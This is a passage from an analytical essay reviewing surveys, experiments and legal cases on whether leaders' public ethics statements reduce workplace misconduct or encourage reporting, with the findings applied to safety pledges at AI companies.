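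Brown and his co-authors found a far weaker link with speaking up, accounting for about 3% of the variation. They studied American work groups and a different outcome, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But they also had different people answer the two kinds of question. Having one person answer both can inflate a correlation if, for example, that person resents their boss.

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the questions at different times, as Zhang, Zhou and Mao (2018) did in *Ethical Leadership and Follower Moral Actions* with 64 leaders and 289 of their followers. They found that ethical leadership was associated with admiration and similar feelings among followers, and through those feelings with moral actions, including reporting unethical issues. The delay helps when a passing mood affects an employee's answers, but not when she has disliked her boss for years.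 The study also leaves open whether followers admired what their leaders said or what they did.

### Supervisors, colleagues and the view from the top

The Ethics Resource Center's *The Importance of Ethical Culture* (2010) uses the 2009 survey to examine how employees rated the ethics of top management, supervisors and co-workers. For each group, it compares employees who gave strong ratings with those who gave weak ones. Among employees who rated top management as strong, 40% had observed misconduct, and 27% of those observers had not reported it. Among those who rated top management as weak, 77% had observed misconduct, and 44% of those observers had not reported it.

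The differences were nearly as large for supervisors, and somewhat smaller for co-workers on most measures:

| Change from weak to strong ratings (relative to the weak group) | Top management | Supervisors | Co-workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who felt pressure to break rules | 75% lower | 69% lower | 54% lower |
| Employees who observed misconduct | 48% lower | 48% lower | 42% lower |
| Observers who reported it | 28% higher | 21% higher | 22% higher |
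| Reporters who experienced retaliation | 80% lower | 78% lower | 59% lower |

The Ethics Resource Center concluded that top management makes the most difference, but many workers take "top management" to mean their own supervisor. When the Center's survey four years later asked workers whom they thought of as top management, 39% named their supervisor and only 26% named the president or chief executive. Some of them worked for very small companies, where the supervisor may well be the owner. Even so, questions about "top management" partly measure what people think of their immediate boss, so the table can't show how much influence a distant chief executive has.

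Co-workers mattered most for financial misconduct, such as misrepresenting the company's accounts. Only 8% of employees who gave their co-workers strong ratings had observed it, compared with 31% of those who gave weak ratings. Co-workers may be well placed to prevent financial misconduct because they would often have to help with it or ignore it.

Supervisors also receive more reports than anyone else. In 2009, 46% of employees who reported misconduct went first to their supervisor, 29% to higher management and only 3% to a company hotline. More recently, Ethisphere found that 60% of reports went to people instead of anonymous channels. The Ethics Resource Center found that employees in companies with weaker ethical cultures were more likely to skip their supervisor and report to higher management, perhaps because they didn't trust the supervisor to act.

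This creates a problem for an engineer whose team skipped a safety test, because the manager who would normally hear her report may be the one who skipped it. A chief executive's speech might help most in this situation, if it persuaded her that someone higher up wanted to know. None of these surveys tested that, though the answer would be more useful than knowing whether chief executives matter more than supervisors on average.

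Senior managers may not realise that staff need persuading. In the 2009 survey, 82% of top managers considered their company's ethical culture strong or fairly strong, but only 56% of first-line supervisors did. Treviño and colleagues write that top managers are often the last to know about an unethical culture, because their status shields them from it or because subordinates don't want to bring them bad news. A chief executive could sincerely believe staff feel safe reporting problems because nobody has told them otherwise.

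Ignorance is not the whole explanation, though, because many senior people have evidently felt the pressure themselves. ACC Docket's *Sustained Ethical Business Performance is a Game of "Follow the Leader"* reports that 30% of top managers in ECI's 2020 survey felt pressure to bend the rules, compared with 17% of employees who managed nobody.

Rank can also create a misleading link between leaders' talk about ethics and reporting. In 2009, 82% of top managers who saw misconduct said they had reported it, compared with 55% of staff who were not managers. Treviño and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in senior positions are less likely to object to unethical practices, so senior managers may exaggerate how often they report. They may also count dealing with a problem themselves as reporting it. If managers are more likely than other staff to say both that they report misconduct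 and that leaders talk about ethics, the two answers will be correlated even if talk has no effect.

To see how large this could be, suppose that 1,000 employees have seen misconduct and 300 of them are managers. Suppose also that 80% of the managers and 50% of the other staff say that leaders talk about ethics, and that 80% of managers and 56% of other staff report what they saw, whatever their leaders say. Then 388 of the 590 people who say that leaders talk about ethics report the misconduct (66%), compared with 244 of the other 410 (60%). The reporting rates differ by six points, although leaders' talk changed nobody's behaviour in this example.

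### Does the tone improve the conduct, or the conduct the tone?

SHRM reports that in the 2013 survey, 20% of workers in companies with strong ethical cultures had seen misconduct, compared with 88% in those with the weakest. Culture alone is unlikely to have caused a difference that large. Employees described both the culture and the misconduct, so seeing misconduct can itself cause a bad rating. An employee who has just seen her boss falsify an expense claim, for example, is unlikely to describe the culture as strong. This must happen often, because managers were responsible for 60% of the misconduct that workers described.

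The Ethics Resource Center nevertheless writes that strong cultures "lead to better outcomes". Its report *The Importance of Ethical Culture* is also inconsistent about the size of the difference. It states that 39% of employees in stronger cultures and 76% in weaker ones observed misconduct, but one of its tables gives 18% and 45% for what seems to be the same question. Both pairs of figures show that fewer employees observed misconduct in stronger cultures.

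Other factors, such as a company's size or profitability, could also affect both its tone and its conduct. The Ethics Resource Center found that companies with fewer than 500 employees were more likely to have strong ethical cultures. Staff at a small company probably hear from the boss more often and have fewer colleagues whose misconduct they could see. At a profitable company, leaders may have time to discuss ethics, and staff may have less need to cheat to reach their targets.

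The same survey asked similar questions every few years, so its results can be compared over time. Between 2007 and 2009 the reporting rate rose from 58% to 63% and observed misconduct fell. Over the same period, the share of employees who rated top management's ethics as strong or fairly strong slipped from 68% to 66%, the lowest the survey had recorded, while ratings of co-workers rose from 61% to 68%. This is some evidence that leaders' tone didn't drive the improvement, because employees' opinions of their leaders should have risen too if it had.

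A fall of two points is small enough to be chance, and national averages could hide companies where leaders did make a difference. But the period included the financial crisis, and the Ethics Resource Center has found that conduct tends to improve for a while after public scandals and hard times. Fear of losing a job or attracting a regulator's attention may have improved conduct more than anything leaders said. A survey taken at an AI company just after a serious accident could show a similar improvement, which would be easy to credit, perhaps wrongly, to the chief executive's speech about the accident.

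Many of the organisations that run these surveys have an interest in the answer. Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* warns that much of the survey research on what makes an ethics programme effective comes from companies selling compliance services, or from researchers working for them. The Ethics Resource Center was a non-profit, but professional associations for compliance staff helped pay for its report on ethical culture, and the defence contractor Raytheon helped pay for its report on leadership. These interests may help explain why the Center's reports so readily describe a correlation as an effect. They don't make the figures false, and the Center did publish the unclear results for reporting.

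### Public statements

None of these surveys measured how often leaders speak about ethics in public. When the Ethics Resource Center asked whether top management talks about ethics, an employee could have been thinking of a television interview, a staff meeting or a remark in the corridor. Leaders who often speak in public may also speak often to staff, and the answers don't separate public statements from internal ones.

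*Leader ethical voice and subordinate job performance* is the closest attempt to study talk separately. It found that subordinates of leaders who spoke up about ethics performed better at their tasks, partly because they identified with the leader and had a better working relationship with him. Better performance does not imply less misconduct, however, and a subordinate who identifies strongly with her leader might work harder for him and also be more reluctant to report him.

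No survey appears to separate leaders' public statements from their internal talk and personal example and then measure misconduct or reporting. Researchers would have to ask about each separately, and compare employees whose leaders behave similarly and say similar things inside the company but differ in how much they say outside it. They would also need to account for rank and take at least some of their misconduct data from company records or other employees. Even then, because leaders choose when to speak, they may have been responding to what was already happening in the company. Only a test that assigned the message at random could rule this out.

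## What happens when leaders' messages are tested in experiments?

Experimenters can avoid many of the problems of surveys by randomly choosing which workers hear a leader's message. Because the choice doesn't depend on how honest the workers are or how well the company is doing, those who hear the message and those who don't are alike on average at the start.

Researchers also need to measure cheating, which people normally hide. Many ask participants to roll a die in private and type in the result, and pay more for higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a particular six is false, but 600 honest rolls should produce about 100 sixes, so if participants enter 300 sixes, about 200 are false.

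### Leaders who could talk to their workers

d'Adda, Darai and colleagues (2017), in *Do leaders affect ethical conduct?*, used the die to test what leaders can do with words and with money. An earlier draft, *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?* by d'Adda, Darai and Weber (2014), describes the set-up. Each participant first rolled once alone, which gave the researchers a rough idea of who was honest. They then formed firms of four people, picked one member of each at random to lead, and had everyone repeat the task ten times. A firm earned more if its average result beat those of other firms. A lie therefore helped the liar's colleagues but made everyone else in the session worse off, much as fraud at one company can hurt an industry.

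Some leaders could send messages to their three workers between rolls, some could hand out bonuses, and some could do both. Leaders in the remaining firms could only watch.

Leaders influenced their workers through both their statements and their use of bonuses. In a draft of their paper, d'Adda and colleagues found that cheating rose significantly more over time where leaders could make statements, and concluded that statements had a stronger effect than bonuses. They were more cautious about that comparison in the published version.

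Workers acted on messages that were free for leaders to send, often by lying. In the draft, firms with active leaders generally cheated more than firms whose leaders could only watch. Leaders who had probably lied when they rolled alone were more likely to encourage lying, and firms that happened to get such a leader misreported more.

This can be reconciled with the theory of cheap talk. A leader who earned more when workers lied had no reason to pretend to want lies, so workers could believe the encouragement, and they also gained by following it. An engineer at an AI company can likewise believe a chief executive who says that the launch date can't slip, because he has little reason to say so unless he means it. But when he says that safety comes first, she has to consider that he may be saying it to please regulators and customers.

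The lottery decided who led each firm and whether that person could send messages, but leaders wrote their own messages. The experiment therefore shows that letting these leaders send messages increased cheating. It is less informative about what would have happened if every leader had asked for honesty, which would be closer to a safety pledge.

d'Adda and colleagues ran a second experiment in which firms did not compete directly. Leaders influenced their workers in the same ways, but more weakly. Comparing two separate experiments is riskier than comparing groups within one, so competition may not be the whole explanation. If it is, the developers of frontier AI are in the worse position, since they compete with one another for customers and staff.

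### Leaders who set an example

Amore, Garofalo and Guerra (2022), in *How Leaders Influence (un)Ethical Behaviors Within Organizations*, studied the actions of leaders who could not send messages. They recruited 240 students in Valencia and put them in firms of four, again with a randomly chosen leader. Before each roll, participants chose either to let a computer roll and record the result, which made lying impossible, or to roll a real die and type in the number themselves. Workers saw which method their leader was using before they chose their own.

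Some leaders chose their method freely, while others had to use the one the researchers gave them. Some leaders could also divide three quarters of the firm's earnings among the three workers, which let them punish a worker with a small share. In the other firms, everyone got an equal share. Workers knew whether their leader had this power, but only found out at the end whether the leader had used it.

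The table gives the odds that a worker chose the computer when the leader used it, divided by the odds when the leader did not. For example, if 18% of workers would otherwise have chosen the computer, doubling the odds would raise that to about 30%.

| Leader's situation | Worker's odds of choosing the computer | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers imposed the method | 1.0 times as high | No |
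| The leader chose the method | 2.0 times as high | Yes |
| The leader chose the method and could punish | 2.6 times as high | Yes |
| The leader chose the method and could not punish | 1.7 times as high | No |

Amore and colleagues conclude that a leader's good example influences workers' choice of method only if the leader sets it voluntarily and can punish. The evidence on voluntary choice is reasonably clear, and the finding makes sense because workers learn nothing about a leader's values from a method that somebody else imposed. The role of punishment is less certain. The effect was statistically significant only for leaders who could punish, but the difference between the estimates for leaders with and without that power is well within the margin of error.

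Leaders who had a choice picked the computer in only 27 of 200 decisions, so the result is based on few cases of leaders setting a good example. Leaders also saw after each roll which methods their workers had used, and some may have switched to the computer because their workers had. This could not happen in firms where the leader's method was imposed, and there it had almost no influence on which method the workers chose.

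But it may have influenced how much they lied. When the leader used the computer, the odds that a worker recorded a six were about a quarter lower, and Amore and colleagues report that this held whether or not the leader had chosen the method. Since imposing a method on the leader hardly changed which method workers picked, the most likely explanation is that workers who typed in their own results lied less. This bears on California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The finding suggests that a leader's example can do some good even when it is compelled, although Amore and colleagues doubt that legal mandates on managers will encourage workers to behave well.

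Most leaders did not set such an example. Those who had a choice typed in their own results 86.5% of the time, and they were not significantly more likely to choose the computer as leaders than when they had played alone. Typing in a result isn't itself a lie, and some participants may have enjoyed rolling dice. But when they played in firms, participants recorded a six in 50.3% of cases, about three times the rate expected from honest reporting.

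When leaders typed in their own results, workers who chose the computer also had roughly 2.3 times the odds of being underpaid as punishment, compared with workers who also typed in theirs. Leaders who used the computer did not punish workers for typing in their own results. Amore and colleagues suspect that these leaders were happy to profit from other people's lies without lying themselves. A manager at an AI company could similarly benefit from another team's dishonesty by running every test himself and never asking how that team finished so quickly.

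The students probably did not need a leader to tell them that lying was wrong. Guerra and Turrini (2025), in *Social norms on unethical behaviors in the workplace*, described the Valencia experiment to new participants in Italy and asked how socially acceptable each choice was. They rewarded participants for matching others' answers, which encourages people to give the common view instead of their own. Participants disapproved of typing in inflated results. They also disapproved of workers who typed in their own results when the leader had used the computer, even if the workers did not intend to lie.

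The people who judged the behaviour had not rolled the dice themselves, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that staff may learn little from hearing in a speech that misconduct is wrong.

The two leadership experiments had conflicting results on whether leaders change the norms themselves. Guerra and Turrini note that in the study by d'Adda and colleagues, workers whose leaders had urged them to inflate results then showed a weaker norm against doing so. Amore and colleagues found no such change, but say they may have had too few participants to detect one. Both d'Adda's and Amore's teams asked about norms right after the game, when participants who had lied had a motive to call lying acceptable.

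### When employers tell workers about their good deeds

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni tested a message from an employer rather than a leader. They hired more than 1,500 people for real paid work and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. This raised the number of those workers who shirked their main duties by 24%, which they attribute to moral licensing.

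The wording may have mattered a great deal. The employer said it gave a sum equal to a share of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programmes, and one version added that this was "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, point out that in a 2017 draft of the study, only the version with those words had a statistically significant effect on misconduct. They argue that few real companies talk about their giving this way. The words gave workers credit for a donation they had not made, which licensing would require.

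Burbano and Chiles ran a field experiment and got the opposite result. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to make market research calls. The workers did not know that the researchers owned the phone numbers and could check each claimed call against what happened. Some workers received information about the employer's social responsibility, and some had to sign an honour code.

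Each worker was supposed to leave five voicemails. Workers who heard about the good deeds falsely reported 0.65 fewer voicemails on average. The honour code reduced false reports by 0.54, and using both messages did little more than using one. Neither message made workers less likely to claim bonuses they had not earned.

A separate survey of roughly 200 full-time American employees offers a possible explanation. Burbano and Chiles asked them to imagine the same kind of job and say how likely they would be to lie. Information about the employer's good deeds lowered that likelihood only among those who believed the employer really was doing good, by making them feel worse about lying. Because the job was imagined, this is weaker evidence than the calls, but it suggests that employees who regard their company's pledges as public relations would not respond to them.

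The two field experiments don't necessarily conflict. They used different tasks and messages, and an employer's generosity could make some people feel obliged to behave well and others entitled to slack off. Burbano and Chiles found some sign of licensing in individuals, since workers who said they volunteered for charities were more likely to misbehave, but they had no evidence that a company's good deeds had that effect.

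How far this applies to a safety pledge depends on what the pledge is about. A donation to UNICEF has no bearing on how well a worker does her job, so she can shirk without feeling that she has undone the good. But an engineer who skips a safety test breaks the pledge itself, so it should be harder for her to treat the pledge as a moral credit and easier for a colleague to point out the contradiction.

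Some safety talk is more like the UNICEF message. A chief executive might tell staff that by working at the company they are helping to protect humanity from dangerous AI. This gives them credit for a good cause whatever they do that day. In List and Momeni's study, workers who received that kind of message shirked more.

### Messages about the work itself

Software developers are more like the staff of an AI company than students rolling dice are. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each posing an ethical problem at work. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and found no difference between their decisions and those of a control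 group.

With 168 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. The decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody had to meet a deadline or risk displeasing a manager. A professional body's code also differs from a chief executive's promise because the body doesn't decide anyone's pay. Even so, the result should worry a company that publishes principles and expects engineers to apply them unprompted.

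Zohar and Polachek (2014) had more success by changing what supervisors said. In their randomised workplace study, *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication*, they asked workers what their supervisor had talked about in their most recent conversation. One group of supervisors then received two private feedback sessions on how far they had brought safety into everyday talk about production, while the control group received none.

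Over the following weeks, workers in the feedback group came to see safety as a higher priority at work, and their safety audit results improved. The control group showed neither change. The audits are the stronger evidence because they did not depend on how workers felt about their supervisor.

This is probably the best experimental evidence that talk about safety can improve conduct. But the supervisors had also learned that somebody was asking their workers about them, which might have made them more careful in other ways, such as checking equipment more often. The messages also came up in ordinary conversations about the day's work. A supervisor who mentions a safety check while setting a production target is telling workers that she expects both, whereas engineers who hear a chief executive praise safety on stage still have to guess what to do when a test conflicts with the launch date.

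### From the experiment to the chief executive

Nobody appears to have published a field experiment that varied an executive's message across a company and then counted internal reports. The experiments above measured lying, shirking, hypothetical decisions and workplace safety. In the dice games nobody could see a colleague cheat, so there was nothing to report, and the games don't show whether a leader's words would make the engineer more willing to tell someone about a skipped test.

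Such an experiment would be hard to run because a public statement reaches the whole company at once, leaving no comparison group that hasn't heard it. A company could instead randomly choose which teams receive a reminder of the statement, but this would measure the effect of the reminder rather than that of the original statement.

The experiment would also need many employees to take part. Suppose the reminder raised the reporting rate from 52% to 66%, a rise as large as the gap in the Ethics Resource Center's 2009 survey between employees whose leaders talked about ethics and those whose leaders did not. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the researchers would need about 190 people in each group who had seen misconduct. If a quarter of employees see misconduct in a year, that means around 1,500 employees in total. Choosing whole teams instead of individuals to get the reminder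 would raise that number, because people in the same team tend to behave alike.

These results are harder to apply to a chief executive, who is more distant from staff than the laboratory leaders were. Those leaders each had three workers, who all knew that the leader was talking to them or could see the leader's choice. A chief executive may have thousands of staff who know him mainly from videos. Amore and colleagues argue that real leaders should have more influence than the leaders in their experiment, because they deal with people face to face over a long time and can promote or fire them. This argument applies well to an engineer's manager, but less well to a chief executive she has never met.

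Public statements also differ from the messages in these experiments because regulators and journalists read them as well as staff. When a leader in an experiment urged workers to inflate their results, the workers had no reason to doubt that the message was meant for them. An engineer at an AI company has reason to wonder whether a public statement is meant for staff or for outsiders. If the leaders in the experiments had known that outsiders would read their messages, more of them might have recommended honesty, and their workers might have taken that advice less seriously.

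The stakes were also small. Participants in Valencia earned about €15 for an hour, including €5 for turning up, and only the researchers lost money when someone lied. At an AI company, staff could lose far more from a delayed launch, and a skipped test could harm people outside the company. That greater danger might make an engineer more careful, but the money and the fear of losing her job might make her less careful. An experiment with stakes this small can't show which effect would be stronger.

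The dice games also lasted only about an hour, too short a time for workers to see a leader break a promise. Even the supervisors in Zohar and Polachek's study had only a few months to change their habits. A chief executive's pledge may have to last for years and through several launches, and an engineer who joins later may know it only from the company's website.

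## Do companies that publicise their ethics behave better?

Large companies usually put their values on their websites, so researchers can compare hundreds of companies without asking employees to remember what a leader said. The companies' behaviour is harder to measure. Several well-known studies use profits or reputation, which are at best indirect signs of misconduct.

### Values on websites

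Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, read the 2011 websites of all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They grouped the 50 most common values into nine categories, one of which combined "integrity" with words such as "ethics", "honesty" and "accountability". About 70% of the companies advertised a value in that category, and only 15% advertised no values.

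They then compared these claims with profit as a share of sales, Tobin's q (a company's market value relative to the value of its assets), customer satisfaction, and how often people brought class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of a large group. Only the class actions have much to do with misconduct, and they are a rough measure of it, because people sometimes sue companies that have done nothing wrong and a lot of misconduct never reaches a court.

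Guiso and his co-authors found that companies that advertised integrity were no more profitable or highly valued than others, and faced class actions about as often. Their customers were more satisfied, perhaps because the values were written for customers. The researchers also suggest that many advertised values mean little, since any company can easily put "integrity" on its website.

Employees' views of their managers were more informative. The Great Place to Work Institute surveys staff at companies that apply for its list of the best employers, and it gave the researchers its data on 679 of them. The survey statements included "Management's actions match its words", which is close to a definition of behavioural integrity, and another that management is honest and ethical in its business practices. Companies that scored higher on integrity tended to be more profitable and more highly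 valued. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between companies, was associated with a Tobin's q (a measure of company valuation) 0.19 standard deviations higher and profitability 0.09 standard deviations higher.

Contented employees may praise everything about their employer, as the Ethics Resource Center's question about executive pay suggested. To allow for this, Guiso and colleagues adjusted for how far employees agreed that their workplace was physically safe, and the link remained. But answers to the two statements about managers had a correlation of 0.91, so it is hard to tell whether it matters that managers keep their word or that they are ethical. The outcomes were also still measures of performance, not misconduct. In the final version, published in 2015, Guiso and colleagues concluded that "proclaimed values appear irrelevant". Their evidence supports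 this well for profits but much less well for misconduct.

They also found that companies listed on the stock market scored lower on integrity than similar private ones. One explanation they offer is that investors also hear what the chief executive of a listed company tells staff. If he publicly fires a manager for breaking the rules, staff learn that the rules are serious, but investors may suspect other violations. He may therefore choose a milder punishment, and staff will conclude that the rules are less serious. The head of an AI company would have the same problem if he wanted to publicly punish someone for skipping a safety test.

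An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), compared the values companies advertised with the values their people held. Guiso and colleagues found no correlation for employees, or even for managers. This is some evidence against the idea that published values attract people who share them.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* describes a larger comparison of the same kind, using the official values of more than 500 organisations and 1.2 million reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. The researchers gave each value more weight if the company listed fewer of them. Innovation counted for 25% at Charles Schwab, which had four values, and for 5% at Quicken Loans, which had 19. They ranked each company against others in its industry by the weight it gave a value, then looked at how positively reviewers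 wrote about that value.

A study of nine common values, including integrity, found no correlation between how much a company emphasised a value and how well employees thought it lived up to it. For four of the nine, including collaboration and diversity, the correlation was slightly negative.

This is good evidence that a job applicant can't learn much about a company's culture from its values page. It is weaker evidence about misconduct, because someone who complains on Glassdoor about a lack of integrity may have seen fraud or may have been promised a promotion that never came. The scores also depend on who writes reviews. And a company that lists 19 values might care as much about integrity as one that lists four.

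### Do companies in trouble talk more?

Loughran, McDonald and Yun (2009), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, got a more damning result when they looked for ethics-related terms in the annual reports that American companies filed with the financial regulator between 1994 and 2006. Companies that used these terms were more likely to face class actions and to score badly on corporate governance, the rules by which shareholders and directors supervise managers. They were also more likely to be "sin" stocks, a label for companies in businesses such as tobacco and gambling.

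Loughran and colleagues conclude that managers who portray their company as ethical are more likely to be misleading the public. That may be true of some managers, but a tobacco company is a sin stock even if it obeys every law, so being a sin stock isn't misconduct in the sense used here. A tobacco company also has more reason than a furniture maker to explain its ethics to investors, as does a company that has just been sued.

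As in the employee surveys, ethics statements can look harmful even when they help, if companies tend to publish them after a scandal. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 companies have just had a scandal, and that 80% of those publish a statement, compared with 30% of the rest. Suppose also that half of the scandal-hit companies and a tenth of the others would break the law in the following year without a statement, and that publishing one cuts those risks by a fifth, to 40% and 8%. About 83 of the 400 companies with a statement (21%) would then break the law, compared with 76 of the 600 without one (13%), even though each statement reduced the risk for the company that published it.

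Companies seem to respond to pressure by changing how they write about ethics. Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business describes research that found the language in large companies' codes of ethics had become more moral as the public paid more attention to corporate behaviour.

Researchers can avoid this problem by finding a change in what leaders say that was unrelated to the company's conduct. Contreras and colleagues propose, but did not carry out, a study comparing companies' tone and behaviour before and after their chief executive died or retired. Researchers could also take a statement that many companies signed on the same day and track their conduct before and after that date.

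### The Business Roundtable's statement

On 19 August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a "Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation" with 181 signatures. Since 1997 the association had held that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. The new statement committed the signatories to "deliver value" to all their stakeholders, including employees, customers and communities.

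Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, checked the 141 signatories with enough data against a database of penalties for breaking federal law. They compared these companies with 3,961 other listed companies, weighted to resemble the signatories on average in characteristics such as size, growth and profitability. They looked at 2018, the last full year before the statement, and 2020, the first full year after it.

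| Type of misconduct | Signatories compared with similar companies | Relative improvement after signing? |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation in the database | 21.2 points more likely | No |
| Labour violation, including workplace safety | 14.3 points more likely | No |
| Environmental violation | 10.8 points more likely | No |
| Major settlement over pay or discrimination | No clear difference | No |
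| Securities settlement or sanction by the financial regulator | No clear difference | No |

Of the large studies of published ethics, this one measures misconduct most directly, and it compares companies before and after the commitment. Its finding that signatories didn't improve is better supported than its finding that they were worse. The lack of improvement holds for every type of misconduct in the table, and it held when the researchers compared 2017 and 2018 with 2020 and 2021 to reduce the influence of the pandemic. The signatories looked worse only on the broader measures, which include many small offences. The median fine for breaking workplace safety rules, for example, is under $10,000. The database also contains only what regulators caught, so a company with more inspections could look worse without behaving worse. Raghunandan and Rajgopal acknowledge that signatories may still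 improve in the long run.

Some evidence suggests that the signatories never planned to change much. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite research by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who found that almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval before signing. A chief executive would normally consult the board about a real change in the company's purpose.

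*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) defends the statement as a costly signal. A chief executive who signs it and then treats workers badly risks public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty, and insincere signers are more likely to face those consequences. On this view, the statement doesn't need to be enforceable, because its purpose is to show investors what a chief executive believes.

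One study tested this using ESG scores, which are commercial ratings of how companies handle environmental, social and governance matters. Companies that had signed a public statement had higher scores in 2019 than other companies on most of the subjects the statement covers, and their scores on employees and communities later improved. They were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

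Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies gave the signatories higher scores than similar companies, but they argue that the scores mostly reward companies for disclosing a lot. In earlier work, they found that the scores were not correlated with companies' records of obeying the law. If they are right, signing predicted more publicity about good conduct.

The withdrawal from Russia is harder to dismiss, since leaving a country costs money. But it was a single decision that customers and journalists were watching closely, so a company that cared about its image had good reason to leave. Few outsiders would notice whether the same company had fixed a guard rail in one of its warehouses. Signing could therefore be a fair guide to a company's public conduct but a poor guide to its everyday conduct. Outsiders would also be unlikely to notice if an AI company skipped a safety test,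 at least until something went wrong.

The order in which companies signed also counts against the idea of a costly signal. The first 181 signed without knowing how the public would react, which was riskier than joining later. If that risk had deterred insincere companies, the first signatories should have had the best records. Instead, they had worse records than similar companies, while later signatories were no different from companies that never signed. However, only 40 late signatories had usable data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

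### When a programme is kept for show

Decoupling, the gap between formal policy and daily practice, could explain why published values predict so little. *The Dangers of Decoupling* (MacLean and Behnam, 2010) argues that decoupling can make misconduct worse.

One study examined a large financial services company where deceptive selling had become normal. Its compliance programme looked respectable to outsiders but was kept separate from selling. Staff could see that the programme had little influence on how people sold or what the company rewarded, so they stopped regarding it as legitimate. They came to see the official rules as a performance for regulators and took their real rules from colleagues and sales targets. New recruits learned the deceptive methods as the normal way to do the job. Meanwhile, the programme reassured outsiders, which gave the misconduct time to spread. When the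 misconduct came out, the company lost its good reputation with outsiders as well.

This is one case, chosen because the misconduct was already known, so it can't show how often a programme kept for show leads to such a result. But the mechanism fits the finding by Treviño and her co-authors that employees saw more misconduct where they thought the ethics programme existed to protect top management. The mechanism also matters for reporting, because an engineer who thinks her company's safety policy is for show will probably think the same of the hotline that comes with it.

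Outsiders can rarely see how a company applies its formal ethics policy, but one American law makes some of this public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, in effect requires listed companies to publish a code of ethics for their senior executives and to announce at once when they exempt any of the top three executives from it. *Placebo Ethics*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, looked for these announcements at 200 randomly chosen companies over a five-year period and found one.

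The other 199 companies probably wrote their codes so loosely that few exemptions were necessary, or granted exemptions without announcing them. In either case, the code on the website had little effect on the people it was written for. It is also possible, but seems less likely, that executives at these companies never did anything that needed an exemption.

### Can a public standard raise conduct over time?

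Defenders of public standards reply that these comparisons cover too short a period. If aspirational talk works through gradual pressure, conduct could take years to improve, and two years of data on the Business Roundtable's signatories would not show the improvement.

Research on the codes of ethics required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers some support for the idea that companies that publicise their ethics behave better. *Study validates effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406 Financial Code of Ethics* (Venzuela, 2016) describes research by Saurabh Ahluwalia, O. C. Ferrell and Linda Ferrell, which found that companies whose senior financial officers adopted such a code had fewer earnings restatements, or corrections to published profits. Many restatements correct honest mistakes, but others follow from mismanagement or fraud, so they are a closer measure of misconduct than profits or reputation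 are.

It isn't clear that the codes were responsible. Sarbanes-Oxley also made executives certify their accounts and tightened the rules for auditors, and a company that took the code seriously probably took the rest of the law seriously too. A code for financial officers is also much narrower than a page of values. It applies to a few named jobs and covers matters such as conflicts of interest and accurate disclosure. Contreras and colleagues note that the regulator's definition of such a code includes prompt internal reporting of violations to a person the code identifies. Employees can therefore learn from the code whom to tell about a violation, which they couldn't learn from a stated value such as "integrity".

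Raghunandan and Rajgopal mention another favourable result, from a 2021 working paper by Chava, Du and Malakar. Companies that discussed the environment in their calls with financial analysts later released less toxic pollution. Executives on these calls are often answering an analyst's question, which Raghunandan and Rajgopal think leaves less room for self-promotion. The analyst can also ask again next quarter. BankTrack had a similar role for the banks that signed the Equator Principles.

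Both results are correlations, and neither concerns a chief executive's general statement about ethics. But they fit the idea that companies honour a promise when it is specific and somebody keeps asking about it. The Business Roundtable's statement was worded generally and signed once, and nobody keeps asking the signatories about it.

### Why courts rarely hold companies to their ethics statements

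Shareholders in the United States who sue companies for breaking their ethical promises usually lose. To prove securities fraud, they must show that the company misled them about a fact that would matter to a reasonable investor, and courts treat most talk about ethics as "puffery", which is too vague or too obviously promotional for anyone to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer after the government barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of compliance failures. They cited passages about integrity in the company's code of ethics, but a federal appeals court called the passages a "textbook example" of puffery. The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, had ruled similarly in 2017 in a case against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive, Mark Hurd, had promoted the company's conduct code and then resigned after an internal investigation found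 that he had broken it. The court held that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and doesn't imply that everyone obeys it. If it did, almost any wrongdoing at a company with a code could become securities fraud, and American stock exchanges require listed companies to have one.

A statement is more likely to support a lawsuit if it was either true or false when the company made it. In 2014 the court that later decided the Cigna case allowed a suit against JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, to go ahead. The company had told investors that it had equipment to limit pollution and teams monitoring it around the clock, but hadn't mentioned that the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution. By the same reasoning, "safety comes first" would probably be puffery if an AI company said it, while "we ran this test on this model before launch" would not. Lawyers who want to protect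 a company therefore have a reason to prefer the first kind of statement, which also gives an engineer less to check.

A statement that cannot be enforced in court may still be of some use at work. A court needs proof, but Guiso and his co-authors point out that colleagues can enforce a norm if they can see someone breaking it. Nobody could successfully sue an employee for having a bad attitude to customers, but colleagues can show that they disapprove. Guiso and his co-authors argue that such norms should be simple and broad, so that anyone can recognise a violation. They add that most people must share the norm and that those at the top must follow it.

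## Have AI companies done what their leaders publicly promised?

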